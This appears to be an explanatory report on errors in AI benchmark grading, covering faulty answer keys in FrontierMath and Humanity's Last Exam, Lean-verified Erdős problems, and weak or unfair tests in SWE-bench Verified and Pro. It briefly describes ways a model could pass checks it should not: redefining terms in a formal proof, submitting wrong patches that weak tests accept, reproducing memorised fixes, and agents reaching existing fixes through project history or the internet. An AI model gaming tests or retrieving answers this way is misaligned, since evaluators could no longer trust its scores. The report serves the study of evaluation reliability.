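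In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a model can run Python code while it works and finishes by submitting a short Python function that returns its answer. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing. Grading requires almost no judgment, but for most problems the program can check only whether a response matches the reference answer, so if the reference answer has a sign error, a model that answers correctly gets no point.

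The first three tiers run from undergraduate problems to problems suited to advanced graduate students. Live Science's *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini could solve around 20% of the questions by April 2025. Epoch AI therefore began a fourth tier at research level and invited several dozen mathematicians to a two-day symposium. It asked each of them to bring a problem based on a technique from their own research, and colleagues in neighbouring fields were to help make the problems harder for current AI systems. A panel of judges would assess the problems and give a prize for the best one, based partly on how long they expected AI systems would fail to solve it.

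Reference answers to difficult problems are harder to check, because a checker needs the same rare skills as a solver. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. Participants told Research in Poland (2025) that no mathematician could solve all 50 problems in Tier 4. If a full solution takes one working day on average, two independent solutions to each of the 350 problems in the first full version would take 700 working days, or about three years of one person's work. Reading the author's solution is much quicker, but a reader can easily accept the author's mistakes.

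### From one error in 20 to 42%

Besiroglu and colleagues had a random sample of the early problems reviewed a second time, and reported that about 1 in 20 needed correction. They considered this comparable to the error rates of other major benchmarks. (A later post, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), gives the original estimate as 7%.)

Errors continued to surface. In January 2026 Epoch fixed two Tier 4 problems, each worth about two percentage points, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The grader for one had rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2. The other had a mistake in its statement, so Epoch corrected it and gave it again to every model that had scored over 10% on the tier. Two solved it. Epoch also found a mistake in the statement of one of its public sample problems. Several models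 had answered 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as printed but not for the one its author intended.

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and said people would check them thoroughly before it released new scores. It published version 2 on 12 June.

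| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

Overall, (135 + 12) / 350 = 42% of the problems were faulty. The share was slightly lower in Tier 4, but the faulty problems there were harder to fix. Epoch removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4, compared with 5 of the 128 in the other tiers.

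The most likely reason the first estimate was so far off is that the second reviewers missed most of the errors. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical", and readers easily overlook a small slip in a long argument. Mathematicians also wrote many of the problems after Epoch made the estimate, and those may have been worse. Bad luck in the sampling is unlikely to explain the gap, because if 42% of problems are faulty, a random sample of 50 should contain about 21 faulty ones, and almost never as few as three.

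All scores rose on version 2, while the ranking of models stayed similar. Before the correction, GPT-5.4 Pro had set a record with 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists 52.4% on Tiers 1–3 for GPT-5.5 Pro. On version 2, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Some of the gap exists because Claude Fable 5 is a better model, so the gap overstates the effect of the corrections.

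The order of the models hardly changed after version 1, so people who had used it to choose between two models were little affected, but those who had used it to judge how far AI was from solving such problems were badly misled. In October 2025 Epoch tried to estimate how much of Tiers 1–3 the models of the day could solve. Across all the runs it had collected, models had solved 165 of 290 problems, or 57%, at least once. When Epoch ran GPT-5 32 times, each doubling of the number of runs added fewer new solutions, and the total levelled off below 50%. Epoch then gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and all 1,000 attempts failed. It estimated that repeated runs of all these models would solve at most 70% of the benchmark. Of the remaining 30%, it set aside 10% for faulty problems and concluded that the other 20% was probably too hard.

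A problem with a wrong reference answer produces the same results as one that is too hard, because more attempts don't help with either. Given the later count of errors, several of those ten problems were probably faulty.

The new scores are also evidence about whether the answers are correct. FrontierMath's answers are so hard to guess that when a model matches one, the answer is very probably right, unless the model and the author made the same mistake or the model had seen the answer. So if a model matches 88% of the answers, probably no more than about 12% are wrong. In 2024, no model solved more than 2% of the problems, so the scores provided almost no check on the answers. Errors in a hard benchmark are hardest to find while it is new, which is also when its low scores attract the most attention.

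### Why filtering against models collects errors

Many builders make a benchmark hard by testing each candidate question on current models and keeping only those that the models get wrong. This also selects questions whose reference answers are wrong.

Suppose experts write 1,000 questions and 5% have wrong reference answers. Models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, so the filter removes 760 of them and keeps 190. No model gives the incorrect reference answer to any of the other 50 questions, so the filter keeps them all. Of the 240 questions that remain, 50 have wrong reference answers, so filtering has raised the error rate from 5% to 21%.

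Writing *w* for the share of questions with wrong answers before the filter and *s* for the share of sound questions that models solve, the share of wrong answers afterwards is

*w* / (*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *s*))

| Sound questions that models solve | Wrong answers among the survivors, if 5% were wrong at first |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 95% | 51% |

The share of wrong answers left after the filter rises as models improve, so a builder who used the same authors and the same filter each year would publish a worse answer key each time. The formula assumes that models never match a wrong answer, but they sometimes do, by luck on a multiple-choice question or because they make the same mistake as the author. If models matched 20% of the wrong answers in the example, 40 of the 230 remaining questions, or 17%, would have wrong answers. Review after the filter also lowers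 the share. If reviewers caught half of the 50 wrong answers, about 12% of the remaining questions would have wrong answers.

Filtering out the problems that models solve can't explain most of FrontierMath's errors. When models solve only 2% of the sound problems, removing those raises an error rate of 5% to just 5.1%. The people who wrote Tier 4's problems tried to defeat the models, but that tier had a slightly lower share of faulty problems than the others. The errors must have come mainly from the writing, and the reviewers missed them.

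The same arithmetic applies to a strong model's failures on an unfiltered benchmark. If the model solves 80% of the sound questions and 5% of the reference answers are wrong, about a fifth of its apparent failures come from errors in the answer key. An analyst should therefore re-check the reference answers to the questions the model failed before concluding that it lacks some skill.

### Humanity's Last Exam

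Humanity's Last Exam used this kind of filter on a large scale. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, released it in January 2025 as a test of expert knowledge across dozens of subjects. The organisers invited specialists around the world to submit questions, and offered them co-authorship of the paper and prizes from a pool of $500,000. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, and the final version has 2,500 questions.

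Contributors first submitted each question to several leading models, and it went forward only if the models failed. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 went forward. Specialists then reviewed the questions in two rounds, but the organisers did not expect them to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes.

Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong reference answers and that the models matched none of them. Those 3,500 questions would all have passed, making up 27% of the 13,000 that did, before any review. The true share may have been higher or lower. Contributors could rewrite a question until the models failed, including by making it ambiguous or misleading.

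In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for scientists, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions using its own literature-search agent and human experts. It estimated that peer-reviewed research directly contradicts about 29% of the answers. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of terrestrial matter, and the reference answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, which lasted for milliseconds, and they predict that it would be a solid rather than a gas.

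When the organisers later ran their own checks, experts disagreed with about 15% of the answers in a general sample and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The gap between 18% and 29% partly reflects how hard it is to decide whether an answer is wrong when the literature is divided. Mathematicians can usually settle such a dispute, but in biology two careful experts may go on disagreeing. Even if only 15% of the answers are wrong, a perfect model would score about 85%.

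### Solving the questions again without the answers

The most direct check is blind independent solving, in which a second expert answers the question without seeing the reference answer or the author's solution. If authors make mistakes on 10% of questions and solvers on 20%, independently of each other, both will be right on 72%. When the answers are hard to guess, two people will rarely arrive at the same wrong one, so nearly every answer on which they agree is correct. A third expert needs to review only the other 28%. Ambiguous questions tend to show up as well, since two people who read a question differently usually give different answers. The method misses a mistake that both people make, for example because they rely on the same false result from a textbook.

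Evaluators who can't do this for every question can do it for a sample. If specialists had taken 20 random problems from the first version of FrontierMath, solved them from scratch and noticed every fault, the chance of finding two or fewer faulty problems would have been about 1 in 500. The sample would have been too small to give a precise error rate, but it would have shown that 5% was far too low.

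AI models can act as extra solvers. When several models from different developers give the same answer and it differs from the reference, a person should check the question. The models' shared answer to FrontierMath's misprinted sample problem was a clue to the misprint.

### Answers that a machine can verify

A program can check the answers to some tasks without comparing them to a reference. For example, it can check proposed factors of a very large number by multiplying them together. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a set of unsolved problems chosen for this property. The solution to each problem is a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to test, and each problem has its own checking program, called a verifier. Since nobody knows the answers, Epoch tests the verifiers on variants that mathematicians have already solved.

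These programs can have errors too. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Epoch removed two problems in July 2026 because their verifiers would have missed correct solutions. Some verifiers accept strong numerical evidence instead of a full proof. A verifier that checks whether an object has the required properties also can't confirm that no such object exists. Epoch very roughly estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could accept, so a model may fail on a problem because it has no such solution.

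Most research mathematics requires proving a general statement, which this method can't handle. First Proof had people grade the proofs. In its second round, four AI systems produced 39 submissions, and 30 specialists reviewed them without knowing their source. Two or three referees read each submission, which meant roughly 80 to 120 reviews. At least one system received a passing grade on 7 of the 10 problems, although Nature reported that the systems fell short of top mathematicians. Referees can judge originality and clarity as well as correctness, but their verdicts are partly subjective, and they have to grade a new set of proofs for each new model.

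The alternative is formal proof. Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which every step of a proof follows fixed logical rules, so a computer can check the whole argument. A grader that uses Lean needs a correct statement of the problem but not a reference proof.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom built FrontierMath Erdős from open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 that were still open in August 2026. He included only conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. He calls the selection very personal, and seven of the problems concern a single topic. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with one attempt, a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

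Because nobody knew the answers, the benchmark has no answer key that could be wrong. Grading against experts' expectations would soon have marked two correct results wrong. Erdős's first problem, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} is an example, and {3, 5, 6, 7} is another, with a smaller largest number. Erdős conjectured that in any such set of *n* numbers, the largest is at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, disproved this. It also disproved the conjecture in problem 74, which Erdős and two colleagues had suspected was true.

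A submitted proof could redefine a word in the conjecture so that the statement becomes trivial, or assume the result. To prevent such cheating, a program called Comparator requires the statement and every definition it depends on to match the original, allows only Lean's standard axioms, and checks the entire proof again with Lean's core program. Users still have to trust that core program, Comparator and the sandbox in which it runs.

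They also have to trust the translation of each problem into Lean. Of the 68 statements, 50 came from Google DeepMind's library of formal conjectures. Epoch used AI to write the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that errors may remain and that Epoch is seeking more expert review. Translation can go wrong when a problem's wording is ambiguous. In an earlier project, an AI system worked on an Erdős problem that included the word "density", which has several technical meanings. The system disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and the question remains open under a third. Both formal proofs were valid, but a person still had to decide which meaning Erdős intended.

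Requiring formal proofs also changes what the test measures. A model may find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean, particularly if the argument uses known results that nobody has yet added to Lean's library. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines of code in Lean. A low score may therefore understate a model's mathematical ability.

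Five models took the first test. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures (3%), and the other four models resolved none. Astra's disproof of Erdős's first problem doesn't count towards the score because it cost $405. Extra attempts with larger budgets and different settings brought Astra's total to five. The official result is good evidence that one model could do something new, because an accepted proof is very unlikely to be wrong. But it doesn't distinguish between the four models that scored zero, some of which may have come much closer to a solution than others.

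Open problems also get solved. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Those solutions may appear in later models' training data. Evaluators can exclude every problem solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest, but each exclusion leaves fewer problems for the comparison.

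## Grading code with automated tests

Lean checks every step of a proof, but software tests check a program only on the cases someone wrote. Tests can pass an incorrect patch or fail a correct one. SWE-bench and its successors, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, all grade patches with tests, and enough people have checked those tests to give a rough idea of how often each error occurs.

### How old repairs become tests

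Careful programmers add tests when they fix a bug. Jimenez and colleagues could therefore turn past bug fixes into thousands of tasks without writing any tests themselves.

A patch must pass two kinds of tests, neither of which the system being evaluated can see. A **fail-to-pass test** fails on the old code and passes with the developers' fix, so it should show whether a patch solves the reported problem. A **pass-to-pass test** passes both before and after the fix, so it should show whether a patch has broken something else. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests, but 60% of tasks have only one fail-to-pass test.

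The developers wrote these tests to check their own fix. A test may therefore require a detail of that fix that nobody could infer from the bug report, which leads to false rejections. It may also omit cases that their fix happened to handle, which leads to false acceptances.

One task comes from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. A user reported that a function's "copy" setting did nothing. A programmer who read only this report might make the setting work. The developers decided to retire it instead, and their test checks for a warning whose exact wording they settled in a later discussion, so a model has almost no chance of guessing it.

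### The first repair: SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove flawed tasks from SWE-bench. For this, 93 Python developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers reviewing each task. They rated, from 0 to 3, how vague the description was and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject a valid solution. A single rating of 2 or 3 was enough to remove a task.

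The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these and other faults. It chose 500 of the roughly 540 that remained, keeping as many of the longer tasks as it could. The best score for its GPT-4o model rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the filter hadn't simply removed the hard ones.

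It did remove some sound ones. If GPT-4o solved 16% of all tasks and 33.2% of the 31.7% that survived, it must have solved about 8% of the rest:

(16 − 0.317 × 33.2) / 0.683 ≈ 8

The estimate is rough because the final 500 tasks are not a random sample of those that passed the screening. OpenAI knew that its rule would discard good tasks and preferred that to keeping bad ones.

Both ratings were meant to catch tasks whose tests might reject a correct patch. Reviewers could note in a free comment that a task's tests were too easy to pass, but they didn't rate every task for this, so Verified had much less protection against wrong patches that pass.

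One outside estimate of how many faulty tasks remained was reassuring. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 invalid. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 would be invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. They thought the total might reach 10% if the tasks that only one or two systems had solved were invalid at the same rate.

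### The 2026 audit of Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they found.

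The audit found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests enforced details of the developers' own solution. In another 26, the tests checked for features the description never mentioned. The remaining seven had various other flaws.

A task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows how a hidden detail can cause a false rejection. A user reported that Pylint's program for drawing diagrams of a codebase's classes ignored type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix included a new function called "get_annotation", which their tests import by name, but the bug report doesn't mention that name. A model could make the diagrams show type hints correctly and still fail, because the test file would stop with an import error before it tested anything. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to remove tasks of this kind from SWE-bench, but their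 filter missed this one, and so did three human reviewers later.

The other example comes from SymPy, a library for algebra. Its function "nthroot_mod" takes three numbers, *a*, *n* and *p*, and looks for values of *x* such that *x*^*n* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. When *a* is a multiple of *p*, that remainder is zero, so *x* = 0 is a root, but a user reported that the function missed it, for instance with *a* = 289, *n* = 5 and *p* = 17. The developers fixed this and two other problems in the same pull request, and wrote tests for all three. SWE-bench Verified gives the model only the report about the missing root. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

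If 82 of the 500 tasks are flawed, at most 418, or 83.6%, are sound. The share of sound tasks may be lower, because the audit didn't cover 362 of the tasks. A perfect programmer who couldn't guess the hidden requirements would score no more than 83.6%, so a model at 80.9% would appear to have almost reached the limit.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because a strong model often failed them. Flawed tasks are more common among those, for the reason given in the previous section. The selection also meant the audit would miss nearly all weak tests, since models usually pass tasks that have them. Even so, the 82 flawed tasks it found make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, well above the 10% that Brand and Denain had allowed for. They had fewer tasks to work from, and their reviewers saw only the ones that every leading system had failed.

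### Solutions that models remember

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those tasks account for 6.2 points on the benchmark, slightly more than the best score rose over those six months.

One of these tasks comes from the web framework Django. Its tests need a new parameter called "edit_only", which the task description doesn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django might have added such a parameter around version 4.1, that the code it was given was a development version of 4.1, and that it would implement the parameter. The model had apparently learned about this later change from Django's published release notes.

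OpenAI then checked for memorised material more widely. For each task in Verified, it used GPT-5 to probe three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 was given the task and its solution, and had 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorised. Another AI model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced the fix or specific wording from some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced one task's description and fix when given only its identification number.

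These tests show that the models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks were affected or how much the exposure raised scores. According to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), Liang and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini could fix most of the benchmark's issues but did worse on issues from outside it. Memorisation would explain the drop, but the outside issues may also have been harder.

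Remembering the fix probably distorts scores most on tasks with bad tests. If the task is sound, a model that remembers the fix might have been able to work it out anyway. But on the Pylint task, a model that doesn't remember the function's name will nearly always fail, however good it is at programming, so the result can depend on what the model has read.

A task can also contain hints to its own solution, which is different from contamination. *What's in a Benchmark?* cites a study by Aleithan and colleagues, who examined 251 patches from an early coding agent and found that the bug report had contained the complete solution in about a third of cases. Aleithan and colleagues regard this as a leak, but Brand and Denain disagree, because users who report bugs often suggest a fix, and many projects ask them to. Brand and Denain's view seems right if the benchmark is meant to measure how well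 a model handles real bug reports, but those tasks are too easy to show whether it can find a solution unaided.

### Wrong patches that pass

Researchers who built earlier programs for repairing software had already run into weak tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on the software that runs PHP programs, in which researchers used the patched version of that software to help judge its own tests.

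SWE-bench has a milder weakness of the same kind. Its harness runs only the test files that the developers changed when they made the fix. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all of each project's tests on passing SWE-bench Verified patches from three coding systems. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed.

They then looked for mistakes that even the full set of tests would miss. Their tool, PatchDiff, has an AI model write tests that give different results for the system's patch and the developers' patch. It found such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches. Two patches may differ without either being wrong, so the researchers inspected 77 of these cases by hand and judged 22 of the patches certainly incorrect. Combining both checks, they estimated that about 11% of passing patches were wrong and that these had raised the systems'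 scores by about six points.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy. A user had switched off automatic evaluation and tried to create the point (1, 2). The program crashed with an error that imaginary coordinates were not allowed. The system's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. The crash disappeared and the tests passed, but SymPy would now accept points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

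In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a higher rate. They had AI models write new tests for the code around each fix. The models then wrote incorrect patches that still passed, and added tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 19.8% of the passing patches from the 30 leading agents on Verified (2,184 of 11,041). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

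If the stronger tests are right, the top agent got 37.8% of the tasks wrong. The original tests rejected its patches for 21.2% of the tasks and accepted wrong patches for another 16.6%, so they accepted about 44% of its wrong patches. That share would be higher if some of the rejected patches were correct. Errors this large also make rankings less reliable, because the tests accept more wrong patches from some agents than from others.

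But a stronger test can be unfair too. In one Django task, the developers changed how the program passes a database password to another program, which needs it as text. Their patch converts the password to text, but the original test tries only "secret", which is text already. Yu and colleagues added a test with a password that isn't text, and 25 patches that had passed now failed. Those patches do have a defect, but Yu and colleagues' summary of the task doesn't say that the program must accept passwords that aren't text. By OpenAI's standard, the added test might count as testing an unstated requirement.

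Yu and colleagues tried to limit this risk by having AI models write alternative patches that should be correct, and loosening any new test that rejected them. Some unfair tests may remain, so their 19.8% could be too high. The 7.8% from running existing tests is probably too low, because it leaves out everything the developers never tested. Wu and colleagues recommend that anyone who adds tests report how many valid patches the new tests accept as well as how many faults they catch. An evaluator can check both on a small scale by asking two programmers to fix the same bug separately, writing a few deliberately wrong fixes, and running the tests on all of them.

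### SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025 to deal with both contamination and unclear tasks. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks in three parts (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025, *SWE-Bench Pro*). Scale AI published 731, kept 858 private for later checks, and took 276 from the private code of start-ups. The public code has copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code. Deng and colleagues expected AI companies to keep such code out of their training data for legal reasons.

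People also rewrote each description and added a list of requirements based on what the tests check. When tests depended on particular function or class names, the description included those names, which would have fixed the Pylint task. Engineers ran each accepted solution several times to find tests with unstable results, and reviewers dropped tests that were irrelevant or too broad. The solutions were longer than in Verified, changing an average of 107 lines across four files.

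Early scores on Pro were low. Scale AI's launch announcement, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), reports a score of 23.3% for GPT-5, at a time when most top models scored over 70% on Verified. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on Verified and recommended Pro. It had found some contamination in Pro, but less often and in milder forms than in Verified, and no model had reproduced a complete fix.

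An independent reviewer objected a day later, after using Claude to help audit 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks. The most common problem was weak tests. One task asked for users to be able to register without an email address, but its tests supplied one. Another task's tests would fail a model that followed the instructions. The developers had written an "is not one of" check that behaved like "is one of", and their tests expected the mistaken results. They later corrected the mistake, but the benchmark had copied the earlier version.

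OpenAI came to a similar view in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The starting point depends on the set-up. Deng and colleagues report 41.8% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, which would reduce the rise from 57 points to 38.5. OpenAI then audited the 731 public tasks. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents with access to the code investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed a view before seeing the filter's analysis.

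The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken, while the engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI sorted the flaws into four kinds.

| Flaw | Usual result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | False rejection | Pylint's tests import a function whose name only the developers knew |
| Underspecified description | False rejection | SymPy's tests cover three problems and the description covers one |
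| Low-coverage tests | False acceptance | A feature for registering without an email address, tested only with one |
| Misleading description | False rejection | A description specifies one space and the test expects two |

The Pylint and SymPy examples come from Verified and the other two from Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports the example about spaces, which comes from the OpenLibrary project.

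OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any faults there would add to both counts. But the engineers saw only flagged tasks, which may have made them quicker to find fault. OpenAI could have tested for both problems by mixing some unflagged tasks in with the ones the engineers reviewed.

### Points earned on broken tasks

The score of 80.3% can itself be checked against the audit. Suppose the best model solved every sound task. If 27.4% of tasks are broken, the sound ones are worth 72.6 points, so the model must have earned the other 7.7 on broken tasks. Using the engineers' count, the sound tasks are worth 65.9 points and the model earned at least 14.4 on broken ones. In general, for a score of *S*% on a benchmark where *B*% of tasks are broken, the minimum is

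*S* + *B* − 100

The model passed about 587 of the 731 tasks. That includes at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agents and the researcher judged broken, or at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers judged broken. These minimums assume that the model solved every sound task, which no model is likely to do, so the real numbers are probably larger. If it solved 90% of the sound tasks, it passed about 109 of the 200, or 153 of the 249.

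Weak tests can explain some of this, but not all of it. A task whose tests miss most mistakes is both broken and easy to pass. The engineers named low coverage as the main problem in tasks making up 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents and researcher did so in tasks making up 4.1%. Even if the model passed all of these, at least 5.0 points by the engineers' count, or 3.6 by the agents and researcher's, came from tasks with a different main problem.

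Most of those other faults should make a task harder to pass. The model may have passed anyway because it remembered the developers' solution from training or found it during the test. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that agents in some set-ups could reach existing fixes through the project's history or over the internet. More innocently, the model may have inferred an unstated requirement from the surrounding code, as a good programmer sometimes can. The reviewers may also have called some tasks broken that were merely difficult. The total score isn't enough to separate these explanations, but someone with the individual results could check which broken tasks the model passed and read its patches.

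### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

A correct patch may still not be good enough to use. The maintainers who decide which changes to include in a project also care whether code is readable and follows the project's conventions. METR, a research non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, tested how much maintainers' decisions differ from the automated grader's.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. The patches covered 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and every patch in the main analysis had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers accepted each patch or asked for changes, without being told whether a person or an AI model had written it.

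Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with decisions their projects made years ago. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 patches that people had written and the projects had originally accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24.2 points lower when maintainers graded their patches than when tests did, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. They rejected some patches for poor style, but others because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to acceptance made little difference.

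METR also used the scores to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, this was about 50 minutes when tests graded the code and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. Both figures are less certain than the gap in scores, because most tasks in Verified are short and METR had to extrapolate.

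The study shows that a company can't assume that a model scoring 60% on Verified will produce usable patches for 60% of its bug reports without further work. But the gap doesn't mean that half of the passing patches are wrong, or that models couldn't do better. Each model had one attempt, whereas a person would normally revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and newer models may write code that they would accept more readily.

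METR found few false rejections when maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests. The patches covered 27 tasks, and the maintainers found a valid patch for only one of them. The studies measured different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding of 82 flawed tasks. A patch can fail an unfair test and also be wrong, and the weaker models in METR's study probably produced many such patches. METR also didn't choose the 31 patches at random. As models improve, more of their remaining failures should come from bad tests, so a grader that worked well enough in 2024 can become the main source of failures two years later without any change to its tests.

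### OpenAI's interest in the result

OpenAI helped make Verified and recommended Pro, then found fault with both. It also competes on these benchmarks and uses the results to decide whether its own models are safe to release. A developer gains commercially when people dismiss a benchmark on which its models do badly. But a safety team also has good reason to look for false rejections, because relying on a test with many of them may lead it to underestimate what a model can do.

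OpenAI had some commercial reason to attack Pro. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored only 31 on Pro in a public index of coding agents, against 64 to 84 on the other tests, before the index's publisher replaced Pro in June. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to 8 July, the week OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol.

However, OpenAI had to withdraw its advice after five months, and its evidence of contamination in Verified began with its own model. Much of the case against the tests also doesn't depend on trusting OpenAI. Anyone can check that the Pylint bug report doesn't include the function's name. University researchers had already found wrong patches that passed Verified's tests, and Yu and colleagues found weak tests about as often in a sample of 150 Pro tasks.

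The independent audit of Pro sampled tasks at random, including many that models routinely pass, and the fault it found most often was weak tests. OpenAI started from tasks flagged as suspicious by a filter that used models' attempts and the records of their failures. Low coverage was the main problem in a minority of the tasks OpenAI found to be broken. The independent audit has limits, since it was one person's work, relied heavily on an AI model and covered only 100 tasks. Still, an auditor who wants to estimate both kinds of error needs to sample passes as well as failures. OpenAI could have done that on a small scale before it recommended Pro, for much less than the cost of the later audit.

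## Grading open-ended work with rubrics, experts and AI judges

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much energy AI systems use to do valuable work, takes as an example an accounting task from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. The task concerns the profit and loss of a music tour. A program could check the totals in a response, but a client would also care about the layout and how well the accountant explained the figures. Two accountants could hand in quite different documents that are both good, so neither an automated test nor a reference answer can settle which is better.

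Experts can compare two pieces of work without knowing who produced them, or they can write a rubric and grade each piece against it. An AI judge can do either job much more cheaply, but its judgments need checking.

### Blind comparison by experts

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks collected from professionals in 44 occupations, each with the work a professional produced for it. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, graders from the same occupation read the request and its reference files, ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and explained their choices. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional's work in 47.6% of comparisons.

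Each model attempted every task three times, and three people graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model took about a year of one person's working time.

The graders could sometimes guess where the work came from, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

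A win rate also depends on the opponent, and it doesn't show how bad the losses were. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. These experts most often called it acceptable but weaker. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in another 23% they preferred GPT-5's work.

### Rubrics written by experts

To write a rubric, an expert lists what good work should contain and avoid, then splits the list into criteria that a grader can judge one at a time. The expert gives each criterion a weight and rewrites any that two graders might read differently. The grader then marks each criterion, and a program adds up the weights of those the work meets.

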